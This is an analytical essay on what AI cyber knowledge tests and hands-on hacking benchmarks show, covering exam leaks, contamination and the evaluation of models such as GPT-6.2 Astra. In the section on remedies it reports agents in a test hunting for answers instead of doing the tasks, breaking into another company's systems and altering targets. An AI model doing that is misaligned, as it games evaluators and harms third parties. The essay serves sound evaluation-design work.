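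One test resembles the stand-alone machines but has many more targets. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) reports that researchers had 19 models attack 300 servers without telling them anything specific about the targets. The best success rate was 69.3%. With 300 servers, the choice of targets typically throws the rate off by less than three percentage points, compared with about 19 for six machines.

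An agent that got into 69.3% of separate servers could pass or fail the OSCP, depending on how often it also took full control and how well it moved around a network. So that figure can't be compared directly with the OSCP's pass mark of 70, though the two numbers are close.

AI agents have also struggled with long tasks. Anthropic entered its Claude models in several human hacking competitions in 2025. In one, for teams from technology companies, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place. Over the next two days it solved only two more and finished 39th of about 180 teams. Claude would have done far better on a one-hour practical examination than on a two-day one. It solved no challenges in the qualifying round for DEF CON, one of the hardest contests.

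By December 2026, that weakness had largely gone, at least on the hardest network AISI had built for such tests. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved this network, called Zero Energy, in all 12 of its runs. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, so refusals did not affect the score, but the score also doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get the model to do. The fastest run took just over five hours without human help, and the speed of progress surprised AISI, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

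Zero Energy seems to have been harder than the OSCP in at least one respect. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts spent five months building and hardening it and deliberately planted no way in, whereas every OSCP machine has one. OpenAI's previous-generation model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt at Zero Energy.

Twelve successes in a row are good evidence that the model is consistent on this network. If its true success rate there were below 78%, such a run would happen less than 5% of the time. But all twelve attempts were on the same network, and the OSCP would present six machines that the model hadn't seen.

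Given these results, a current agent could very likely break into enough OSCP machines to pass. OffSec's ban on automatic exploitation might slow it down, though it is unclear whether an agent writing its own attack code would count as automatic. Whether the agent's written exam report would pass is harder to predict, because nobody marked an agent's report by OffSec's standard in the tests described here.

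## What happens to a pass when the questions or machines leak?

A dump site is a website where people post examination questions they have remembered or copied. Anyone who memorises enough of the answers can pass a written examination without understanding the subject, and will receive the same certificate as everyone else who passes.

It doesn't take many questions. Suppose a candidate would get 55% on an honest attempt and the cut score is 65%. If a fraction f of the paper has leaked and the candidate has memorised all of it, the expected score is

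f + 0.55(1 − f)

This reaches 65% when f is 0.22, so 22 leaked questions in a hundred turn a clear fail into a pass.

Cheats also make up a larger share of certificate holders than of candidates, because they pass more often. If 5% of candidates cheat, and 90% of cheats pass compared with 40% of honest candidates, nearly 11% of new certificate holders will have cheated.

### Protecting a written examination

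The simplest protection is a large pool of questions, like the one ISC2 set out to build in 2022. If each person remembers 20 questions and no two remember the same ones, it takes six people to leak 110 questions, or 22% of a pool of 500. Leaking the same share of a pool of 5,000 takes 55 people.

Certifiers can also look for odd patterns in the answers. Suppose a candidate gets 45 of 50 long-used questions right but only 13 of 25 new ones. If the two sets are equally hard, an honest candidate with the same total would show a gap that large about once in 2,400 sittings. The gap is suspicious, but among 20,000 honest candidates with that total, about eight would show it by chance. A certifier should therefore have other evidence before revoking a certificate.

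Wrong answers can provide that evidence. Dump sites contain mistakes, and a candidate who repeats a site's mistakes on question after question probably studied from it. Two candidates who make the same unusual mistakes may have used the same source or copied from each other.

### The OSCP solutions of 2019

Practical examinations leak too. In January 2019, someone began publishing solutions to machines from the OSCP examination. According to OffSec's *Cheating Attempts and the OSCP* (2019), the person claimed that candidates were buying walkthroughs (step-by-step solutions), that proctoring didn't stop them, and that OffSec had ignored several warnings. OffSec replied that it protects the privacy of everyone involved, including cheaters, so people who report cheating often receive only an acknowledgement.

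OffSec withdrew the leaked machines and added others over the following days. It said that candidates noticed no disruption and that such leaks "happen from time to time".

The company also described some of its defences. It sometimes takes no action against groups that sell walkthroughs, because knowing what they sell makes it easier to catch their customers. It keeps several versions of some machines and makes them look alike, so a candidate who has bought a solution may not realise that the machine has changed. After catching a cheat, it searches past examinations for others who used the same method. It revokes all of a cheat's OffSec certificates and bans them from ever buying from it again.

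These measures seem sensible, but OffSec gave no figures for how many people cheat or how many it catches. On its help page *What should I do if I encounter or suspect cheating*, OffSec still asks people to report anyone who offers to take an exam for someone else.

Proctoring is better at catching someone who takes the exam in a candidate's place than a candidate who bought a walkthrough. OSCP candidates may use notes, and a proctor can't easily tell where the notes came from. When OffSec introduced proctoring, it said the change did not devalue earlier certificates. That is fair to honest holders, but an employer can't tell which of those certificates were earned honestly.

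### CREST and NCC Group

In August 2020, files about CREST's examinations appeared on GitHub and Dropbox. Some carried the name of NCC Group, a consultancy and CREST member. Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data* reported that the files included step-by-step guidance on passing. It also reported that someone had posted CREST's multiple-choice questions with answers, so both the written and practical formats had leaked.

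CREST told its members that it had already retired the leaked parts between June 2018 and July 2020, according to The Register's *CREST* (2020). A few days later, it suspended two of its practical certifications, for infrastructure and web application testers, for up to a month while it reviewed their contents (The Register, *CREST cancels two UK infosec accreditation exams*, 2020).

An independent investigator then spent much of a year on the case. Muncaster (2021), in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal*, reports that the investigator interviewed 22 people and found 25 files of concern among about 400. On two occasions between 2012 and 2014, NCC Group employees or candidates had broken CREST's code of conduct and their confidentiality agreements. One had improperly discussed the examinations, and another had written notes based on them. CREST held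 NCC Group "vicariously responsible" as their employer and imposed new security and process requirements, but did not expel it.

The inquiry found no evidence that any candidate had gained an unfair advantage, or that NCC Group had known about or condoned the breaches. NCC Group (2021) stressed both findings in its response. Nobody established who had posted the files, according to PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* (2021).

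When few people sit an examination, an absence of odd results is fairly weak evidence that nothing leaked. Suppose 40 candidates from one company take it and half would normally pass. Chance alone typically moves their pass rate by about eight percentage points, so leaked notes that raised it from 50% to 60% would hardly stand out. Good training could also produce a high pass rate.

The dates are also worrying. If the notes described parts of the examination that CREST began to retire only in 2018, those parts stayed in use for at least four years after somebody wrote them down. Outsiders can't check how much this mattered, because CREST did not publish the investigator's full report. CREST said it had promised witnesses confidentiality, according to The Register's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021). The promise may have been necessary to get anyone to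 talk, but some people in the industry suspected CREST of covering up the affair.

### Why a leaked machine does more damage

A leaked question is worth about 1% of a hundred-question paper, while a leaked stand-alone machine is worth 20 of the 70 points needed to pass the OSCP and saves the candidate several hours for the other machines.

Suppose a certifier has 30 stand-alone machines, gives each candidate three at random, and five have leaked. About 43% of candidates will get at least one leaked machine. If the same share of a written examination's questions (one in six) leaked, a candidate who would score 55% without the leak would score about 62.5% and still fail.

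Replacing a machine also takes more work than replacing a question. Somebody has to build it, hide a flaw in it, and check for easier ways in that the builder overlooked. The certifier then has to find out whether the new machine is as hard as the old one. Trying it out unscored, as ISC2 does with new questions, could take an OSCP candidate four or five hours, whereas each ISC2 trial question takes about a minute.

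A certifier can reduce this cost by keeping spare machines ready. OffSec replaced its leaked machines within days, while CREST had to suspend two certifications. But the spare machines also cost money, and the certifier can't recover any of it until it uses them.

### Where the questions for AI tests come from

Researchers often get certification questions for testing AI from the same websites that certifiers worry about. Keppler and colleagues automatically collected the questions for CyberCertBench from ITExams, ExamTopics and Free-Braindumps. Noever and Ciolino credit ExamTopics for the practice questions in the larger of their two sets. All of these questions were public, though some may come from real examinations and others may be imitations.

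The models are trained on a great deal of text from the web, which may include these questions with their answers. This is called contamination, and it affects a model's score in the same way that a dump site affects a human candidate's. It can happen by accident, and a developer may not even know that the questions were in the training data.

Keppler and colleagues share the full text of their questions only with qualified researchers who request it, because others may own the rights to the questions. The original pages are still online, so the test isn't private. Noever and Ciolino released their whole set openly, which created another way for the questions to enter later models' training data.

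There is some evidence that the models haven't simply memorised the dump sites. They did much worse on CyberCertBench's Fortinet product questions than on its Cisco questions, although both sets came from the same group of websites. A model that had memorised everything on the sites should have done well on both. But memorisation could still explain the gap if the models saw the Cisco questions more often in training.

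A better check would use the sites' mistakes. If a model tends to choose a site's wrong answer over other equally tempting wrong answers, it has probably learned from that site or a copy of it. Keppler and colleagues, however, corrected or removed questions whose posted answers looked wrong.

### Rewording the questions

Another way to check for memorisation is to reword a question and see whether the model still gets it right. Ul Haq and Cabot (2026), in *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, did this with software testing certifications. They gave 60 models the 1,171 multiple-choice questions from 30 sample papers. The certifying body publishes these papers with the answers, so they were available without a leak.

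Two models, versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reached the pass mark of 65% on every paper. For each of the two, Ul Haq and Cabot picked up to four questions per paper that the model had answered correctly, one for each level of difficulty. They altered these in six ways to make 515 new versions, and a certified software tester checked that the meaning hadn't changed. GPT-5 got 93.6% of the altered questions right and Gemini 91.5%. The table shows how many each model got wrong after each kind of change, which they applied to about 86 questions on average:

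| Change | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Some words replaced by synonyms | 3 | 8 |
| One neutral sentence added | 4 | 7 |
| Several neutral sentences added | 5 | 8 |
| Options put in a different order | 4 | 5 |
| Irrelevant options added | 5 | 7 |
| All options replaced, with "none of the above" as the right answer | 12 | 8 |

(Gemini's errors in the table add up to 43, but its total score implies 44.)

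The models had answered all the chosen questions correctly, so their scores could only fall from 100%. Some drop was likely even without any memorising, because some correct answers are lucky. The drops of 6.4 and 8.5 percentage points therefore don't measure how much of the original scores came from memorising.

A candidate who knows the answers to 80 out of 100 questions and guesses the other 20, with four options each, will get about five guesses right and score about 85%, close to GPT-5's 84% on the original papers. If we reword those 85 questions and ask them again, the candidate will still know 80 but will guess only about one of the other five correctly. The score on those 85 questions will fall from 100% to about 96%, even though the candidate had memorised nothing.

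Ul Haq and Cabot could have separated luck from memorising by asking the same questions again, unchanged. This matters especially for GPT-5. Its answers can vary between runs, so they ran it three times on the original papers and averaged the results.

The "none of the above" change also tests something different from the others, because it removes the right answer and the model has to reject every other option instead of recognising a good one. This change caused more than a third of GPT-5's errors.

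The high scores on the altered questions don't prove that the models understand software testing either. The models made few errors when the options were reordered, so they weren't just repeating memorised answer letters. But one question was reworded so slightly that a person who had memorised the original paper would have no trouble with it. "Which of the following statements is true for feature phones?" became "Which of the given claims is true for feature phones?"

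The best evidence against wholesale memorising is that all 60 models failed the same 15 questions, although the answers to those were public too. In one, the options for a typical input device for games were a microphone, a steering wheel, a touch screen and a joystick, and the official answer was the touch screen. A model that had memorised the answer sheet would have chosen it, however odd it seemed.

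### Which remedies work for AI

Writing new questions helps against leaks for models as well as for people. A question written after a developer has finished collecting training data can't be in that data. But if a model scores 85% on old questions and 75% on new ones, the new ones may just be harder, even if the old ones never leaked. Researchers can check by giving both sets to people who haven't seen either. The new questions also have to stay off the web, or the next model may be trained on them.

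Keeping the questions private helps, but the testing itself can leak them. When researchers test a model that runs on its developer's computers, they send the developer every question. A contract can forbid the developer to train on them, much as CREST's agreements forbade candidates to discuss its examinations, but the test still depends on the developer honoring the contract.

Hands-on tests need a further check, because an agent can obtain the proof of success without doing the task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents in an internal cyber security test tried to find the test's answers instead of solving its tasks, and broke into another company's systems in the process.

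A replay check would catch many such shortcuts. The tester repeats the attack that the agent claims to have used on a fresh copy of the target, from the agent's assigned starting position. PentesterLab's *Reward hacking, shrinking harnesses, LLM-first SAST and agents that cheat* (2026), a newsletter from a security training company, recommends this for every successful attack, because agents sometimes change the target or use information that an attacker wouldn't have. OffSec's rule that a reader must be able to repeat the attack from the candidate's report has a similar purpose. With an agent, the tester can record every command and rerun the attack automatically.

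Replaying an attack doesn't detect contamination, though. If an agent learned the solution from a published walkthrough, the attack will work just as well the second time. Only a new machine can show whether the agent could have found the way in by itself, and good ones take a long time to build. Experts spent five months building the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network.

Punishment is much less useful for AI than for people. A penetration tester who cheats may lose a certificate and a job, which discourages others from cheating. A lifetime ban does not deter a model that learned the answers in training. The developer is easier to deter because customers and regulators can hold it responsible for how it trains and tests its models, much as CREST held NCC Group responsible for its employees.

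## What can an AI cyber knowledge test establish, and what can it not?

Suppose a developer has ruled out leaks and contamination, and its new model answers 90% of a set of security questions correctly. A person with that score would probably have some practical skill too. Whether the model also has practical skill depends on how the person and the model each learned the answers.

People usually pick up knowledge and skill together, so measuring one gives some evidence of the other. Hunter's path model, in which ability improves performance largely through job knowledge, describes people who learn this way. But a language model can learn from textbooks, forum posts and accounts of old attacks without running a command.

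Models now learn from practice as well as from text. According to xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the company trained that model on coding, office work and computer-aided design using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. But the text and the practice come from different stages of training, and a developer can add more of one without the other. How much a model knows is therefore a poor guide to how much it has practised.

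### The argument against borrowing human examinations

OpenAI advertised GPT-4's high score on the American bar examination. In reply, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that such results reveal very little about how well a model would do a lawyer's work. One of their reasons was contamination, meaning that the model may have seen the test questions in training, but their other reasons apply even to new questions. A model has read so many similar questions that it can often answer a new one with shallower reasoning than a person would need. Professional examinations also give too much weight to subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at.

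Medical researchers make the same argument. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a licensing examination checks the basic knowledge a doctor needs before starting to practise. Deborah Raji and colleagues argued in NEJM AI in 2025 that such examinations can't measure a model's clinical ability. The Science News article *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* describes their argument and cites a review in which only 5% of studies of medical language models used real patient data.

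In Tamblyn and colleagues' study, doctors with lower multiple-choice scores later had more complaints upheld against them. Raji also told Science News that multiple-choice questions don't indicate how well real doctors perform, which goes too far given this result. The argument is better without this claim, because multiple-choice scores can be informative about doctors and still be much less informative about a model.

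Some medical results suggest a similar gap between knowledge and practice. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 96% of one set of licensing questions correctly, according to *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*. On BRIDGE, a test that uses real clinical records, models handled fewer than half of the tasks (Medical Economics, 2026). But the BRIDGE tasks may simply be harder than the licensing questions, for doctors as well as for models.

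*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) states the argument formally. It represents a way of understanding a concept as a function that marks every possible statement or example as right or wrong, and correct understanding is one such function. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can detect every human misunderstanding. A person who answers them all correctly must therefore understand the concept. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does, a model may answer the same questions correctly without understanding it.

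In one study, seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of their definitions were correct. For the concepts they defined correctly, the models still failed about 40% of the tasks that involved producing or editing an example, and they misclassified about 27% of examples, where guessing would get 50% wrong. The models date from early 2025 or before, and none of the concepts came from security.

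The formal argument overestimates how well people can apply what they know. Many people can define a sonnet but couldn't write one. Among the American soldiers and sailors who took both kinds of test, written and hands-on scores correlated at only about 0.47, so a high written score doesn't guarantee practical skill in people either. The useful comparison is how far practical skill falls short of knowledge in people and in models.

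### A small comparison with students

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, make part of that comparison possible. They used language models to turn published solutions from hacking contests into 1,996 multiple-choice questions, then removed the options to make an open version of each. In one question, an attacker can run commands on a server but sees only whether each command succeeded. The candidate has to find out whether the server holds any files whose names begin with "f", either by picking one of four commands in the multiple-choice version or by coming up with a command that works in the open one.

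Five undergraduates who play in such contests answered a sample of both kinds. The third column below removes the points that guessing would earn on four options, using (score − 25%)/75%. The last column divides the open score by that corrected figure:

| | With options | Corrected for guessing | Open | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 83.8% | 50.7% | 61% |
| Five students | 63.3% | 51.1% | 32.7% | 64% |

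GPT-4o scored higher than the students and lost about the same share of its score without multiple-choice options. This suggests that recognising an answer without being able to produce it isn't peculiar to models. But the comparison included only five students, and a person marked their open answers while a language model marked GPT-4o's.

The students didn't attempt the challenges behind the questions, so we can't compare how well they turn a correct plan into a working attack. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports a 19.5% success rate for GPT-4o on actual challenges without reference material to search. The survey concludes that the main difficulty is applying knowledge, not storing it.

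### What a pass does to the odds

Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of 100 candidates can break into a typical test machine. If 90% of those 40 pass a written examination, 36 of them pass. If 30% of the other 60 also pass, perhaps by cramming, they add 18 more. Of the 54 who pass, 36 can break into the machine, so a candidate who passes has a 67% chance of being able to do so, compared with 40% for all candidates.

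Now suppose all 100 pass. Forty of them can still break in, so the chance that any given one can is still 40%. The examination may be accurate and fair, and all 100 may know the subject well, but we have learned nothing about who can break in.

In general, a pass multiplies the odds of ability by

share of able candidates who pass / share of other candidates who pass

For the human candidates this ratio is 3, which turns odds of 40 to 60 into 120 to 60. The argument against transfer amounts to saying that the ratio is closer to 1 for language models, because reading alone can get a model through. The middle row of the table shows an intermediate case:

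| Able who pass | Others who pass | Able, given a pass | Able, given a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 67% | 9% |
| 95% | 85% | 43% | 18% |
| 100% | 100% | 40% | nobody fails |

In the middle row, a pass barely changes the chance that a model has the ability, but a fail cuts it by more than half. A knowledge test that most models pass may be more useful for spotting weak models than for identifying strong ones.

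Harder questions help only if practical ability helps a candidate answer them. If 60% of candidates with practical ability and 10% of those without it pass a harder test, a pass raises the chance that a candidate has that ability from 40% to 80%. If the new questions are only more obscure, and 60% of both groups pass, the chance stays at 40%.

The starting probability also matters. If hands-on tests have already shown that 90% of the newest models can break into such machines, a new model that passes the written test probably can too. But if every model passes the written test, a pass adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 90%.

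### Knowledge is still needed

One reply is that nobody exploits a flaw they have never heard of. Ji and colleagues argue that a contestant needs technical knowledge both to recognise a flaw and to exploit it. They built a scaffold that lets a model look up relevant knowledge at both stages and gives it better tools. With it, the number of challenges solved in one set of 100 rose from 39 to 73. Some of the improvement may come from the tools, but the result fits the view that missing knowledge was limiting the model.

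*When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko and Islam, 2026) suggests that this is changing. It studied packages of written procedures that an agent can load before a task. Across many fields, such packages raise success rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, although agents did worse with them on 16 of 84 tasks. In offensive security the benefit was much smaller, and in one setting the instructions made performance worse. An agent gains little from written procedures if it already knows them, or if it can learn what it needs by trying things and reading the output.

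Knowledge is necessary for practical skill, which supports treating a low score as a warning sign but gives little reason to be impressed by a high one.

### Strong models tend to be strong at everything

A better reply is that a knowledge score could predict practical success even if knowledge itself contributed little, provided that models that do well on one test do well on most others.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Knowledge tests often agreed with reasoning tests as closely as tests of the same thing agreed with each other, both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after. If the knowledge tests mainly measured knowledge, they should have agreed more with each other than with reasoning tests. The result therefore supports the reply, because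 it suggests that much of what these tests measure is general ability.

All 56 benchmarks, however, consist of single prompts and answers, and none has an agent work on a live system. Desai and colleagues also found that the format of two tests was about twice as strong a predictor of how closely their rankings agreed as their subject was. A multiple-choice exam and a day-long hacking test differ in format much more than any two tests in the study.

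Correlations across a wide range of models can also mislead. Among children aged 5 to 12, shoe size correlates with arithmetic skill because both increase with age. Similarly, newer and larger models usually know more and can do more. A company choosing between this year's leading models is comparing models of about the same age, so the correlation may nearly vanish.

That seems to have happened in the tests by Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*. They work for Alias Robotics, which makes two of the models below. SecEval and CyberMetric are sets of multiple-choice questions, and Cybench is the set of hacking challenges that Lin and colleagues also used:

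| Model | SecEval | CyberMetric | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 72% | 89% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 87% | 28% |
| alias0 | 78% | 88% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | 71% | 88% | 10% |

The four models scored within two points of each other on CyberMetric, but on Cybench the best model solved three times as many challenges as the worst. The model that scored highest on SecEval came third on Cybench. Personnel researchers would call this range restriction, because the comparison includes only models that already know a great deal. Four models are too few to estimate a correlation, but the knowledge test scores would have been a bad way to choose between them.

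Even if test scores correlated strongly with hacking ability, we could use them only to compare models. We could infer that a model scoring 90% would probably be better at hacking than one scoring 60%, but not whether either could break into a particular company.

### Hands-on tests rest on assumptions too

Defenders of knowledge tests can also point out that practical tests need justification too. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on tests of AI agents, asks whether a score predicts how the system will perform in use. Few tests of either format come with evidence that their scores do. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes that many benchmarks are largely useless, citing a review of 445 language model benchmarks in which more than half used a disputed definition of what they measured or gave none. That conclusion is too strong, since a test may work well even if its designers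 never defined what it measures, but users of such a test cannot tell whether it does.

Results on one practical test can also be a poor guide to results on another. In tests by Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, alias1 solved 67% of a set of basic hacking challenges, 31% of Cybench, and 22% of a set that involved industrial and mobile robots. A factory owner who saw only the 67% would likely have overestimated the risk to the factory's robots.

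This objection is sound, but a practical test still requires one fewer inference than a written one. When an agent breaks into a test machine, we have seen it do so and have to infer only that it could do the same elsewhere. When a model answers questions about breaking in, we also have to infer that it could break in at all.

### "The model knows the facts"

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that researchers state what they take a score to mean and what decision it should inform before treating it as a sign of ability. The same 90% score can be good evidence for one claim and almost irrelevant to another.

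A knowledge test best supports the claim that the model knows the facts. To make that claim properly, a tester needs questions that cover the field, checked answer keys, and some assurance that the model hasn't simply memorised the questions. It also helps to ask for the same facts in more than one way. GPT-4o's scores of 88% and 51% came from the same material, so reporting only the first would overstate what the model knows.

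A hands-on test adds little evidence about an AI's knowledge, because an agent may fail to break into a machine despite having all the relevant knowledge, or may succeed by finding the crucial fact in a manual.

### "It can explain an attack to a person"

A knowledge test partly supports this claim, because a model that gets the facts wrong will explain them wrongly. But a multiple-choice test doesn't require the model to explain anything. Even an open question checks only the content of the answer, and a correct command may be useless to a novice who doesn't know where to type it.

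The right way to test whether a model makes people better at attacks is to give people a task and let a randomly chosen half of them use the model. RAND's trial did this, and chatbots that would do well on a written test produced mostly small or uncertain improvements. Such a trial needs about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 30% to 50%. A smaller trial that finds no clear benefit may have missed a real one.

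A hands-on test can check part of the claim. If a tester follows the model's explanation step by step and gets into the target system, the explanation was accurate and complete, at least for someone with the tester's skill.

### "It failed, so it can't do it"

Low scores are easy to misread in both formats. On a knowledge test, a model may know the answer but give it in a form that the marking program rejects. Desai and colleagues compared their model rankings with those from an older project that had tested some of the same models on 14 of the same benchmarks. The rankings agreed well on ten of them, with an average correlation of 0.74. On the four where the model had to write an answer that exactly matched a label, the correlation was only 0.25, probably because the older project had shown the models sample answers first.

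Hands-on failures have even more possible causes. Ji and colleagues read the logs of earlier experiments and found agents that lacked a necessary software library and couldn't install it. In one challenge, an agent correctly worked out that it had to factor a large number. It ran out of time trying to calculate the factors itself instead of checking online databases, which list the factors of many such numbers. Scoring can also hide progress. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* notes that an agent gets no credit if it completes nearly the whole attack but fails to submit the final string.

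The scaffold can change a result a great deal. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues reported that GPT-5 solved 28% of Cybench, while Lin and colleagues reported 46% and 49% with two other scaffolds. The versions of Cybench differed slightly, but that can't explain such a large gap. A tester who had seen only the 28% result would have underestimated the model.

Refusals lower scores too. If a model could solve 60% of the tasks but refuses 40% of them at random, it will score 36%. A tester should therefore count refusals separately, or test a version without safeguards.

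Repeated failure is also weaker evidence than it looks. If an agent fails at a target ten times out of ten, we can only rule out success rates above about 26% with 95% confidence, and that bound applies only to the scaffold and time limit in the test. Before arguing that a model lacks a capability, a tester needs to try several good scaffolds, with refusals removed and plenty of time, and ideally have someone else try to make the model succeed.

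### "It can carry out an attack alone"

A knowledge test gives almost no support to this claim. The clearest example is GPT-3.5, which got a perfect score on a quiz about the OSCP without interacting with a machine. The table of CAIBench scores gives a more recent example.

Evidence that a model can hack has to come from a test in which an agent attacks systems it hasn't seen before, without hints or human help, and someone checks that it didn't take a shortcut. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes on the Zero Energy network are evidence of this kind. They also show that the argument against transfer doesn't imply that models can't hack. Current models can both answer the questions and do the work, but we know they can do the work only from practical tests like this one.

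A hands-on test supports claims about what an AI agent can do against systems like those in the test. If nobody was defending those systems, the test doesn't show how the agent would do against a company whose staff notice the attack and respond. A tester can find out by adding defenders.

### "It could do a security job"

Neither format supports this claim by itself. A hands-on test shows that the agent can do one part of one job. The knowledge test may cover more of the job, because CISSP-style questions include law, risk and staff access, which no hacking challenge involves, but it only shows that the model knows about these subjects.

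Like human certification, AI testing lacks a fair measure of work over time. An employer could give an agent real assignments under supervision and have experienced staff judge the results without knowing who did the work. They would need to assess the flaws the agent found, whether it kept to the systems the client had agreed to, and whether its report was useful. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues want tests that reflect the work of security staff, but say they can't yet guarantee that current benchmarks do, including the practical ones.

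In 2023, AI Snake Oil suggested studying professionals who use AI in their work rather than asking whether a model could replace them, partly because it considered replacement far-fetched. The advice is still useful now that agents can do much more by themselves, because many employers will want to know what a tester and an agent achieve together.

### How one developer uses the scores

AI developers publish system cards, also called model cards, which describe a new model and the tests it has taken. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, gives both kinds of score. WMDP is a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cyber security that could help someone do harm:

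| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP cyber questions | 79% | 91% |
| Cybench hacking challenges | 43% | 53% |

Both scores rose, as we would expect if newer models improve at everything. But the model still failed almost half the challenges, so a reader who saw only the 91% might wrongly think it had nearly mastered the subject.

xAI based its judgment of the cyber risk on Cybench. It also tested the model before adding safeguards, so refusals from its safety training shouldn't have lowered the score. Both choices fit the claim it was assessing, which was about what the model could do. Its conclusion is harder to accept. It reasoned that Grok 4.20 didn't exceed the best existing models and so didn't substantially increase the risk. An attacker could indeed have used another model instead, but this says nothing about how dangerous that level of skill is. If every developer except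 the leader argued this way, only one company would ever have to answer that question.

By August, xAI had dropped the WMDP questions from the cyber section. It lists four cyber tests for Grok 4.6, including CyberGym, which uses flaws in real software. The earlier *Grok 4.5 Model Card* had already listed only CyberGym and HackerBench under cyber. Both cards keep the WMDP questions in their biology and chemistry sections. The lists give no reason for the difference, but cost is a likely one. Giving an agent a fresh server to attack costs very little, whereas a practical biology test may need a laboratory, trained staff and months of work.
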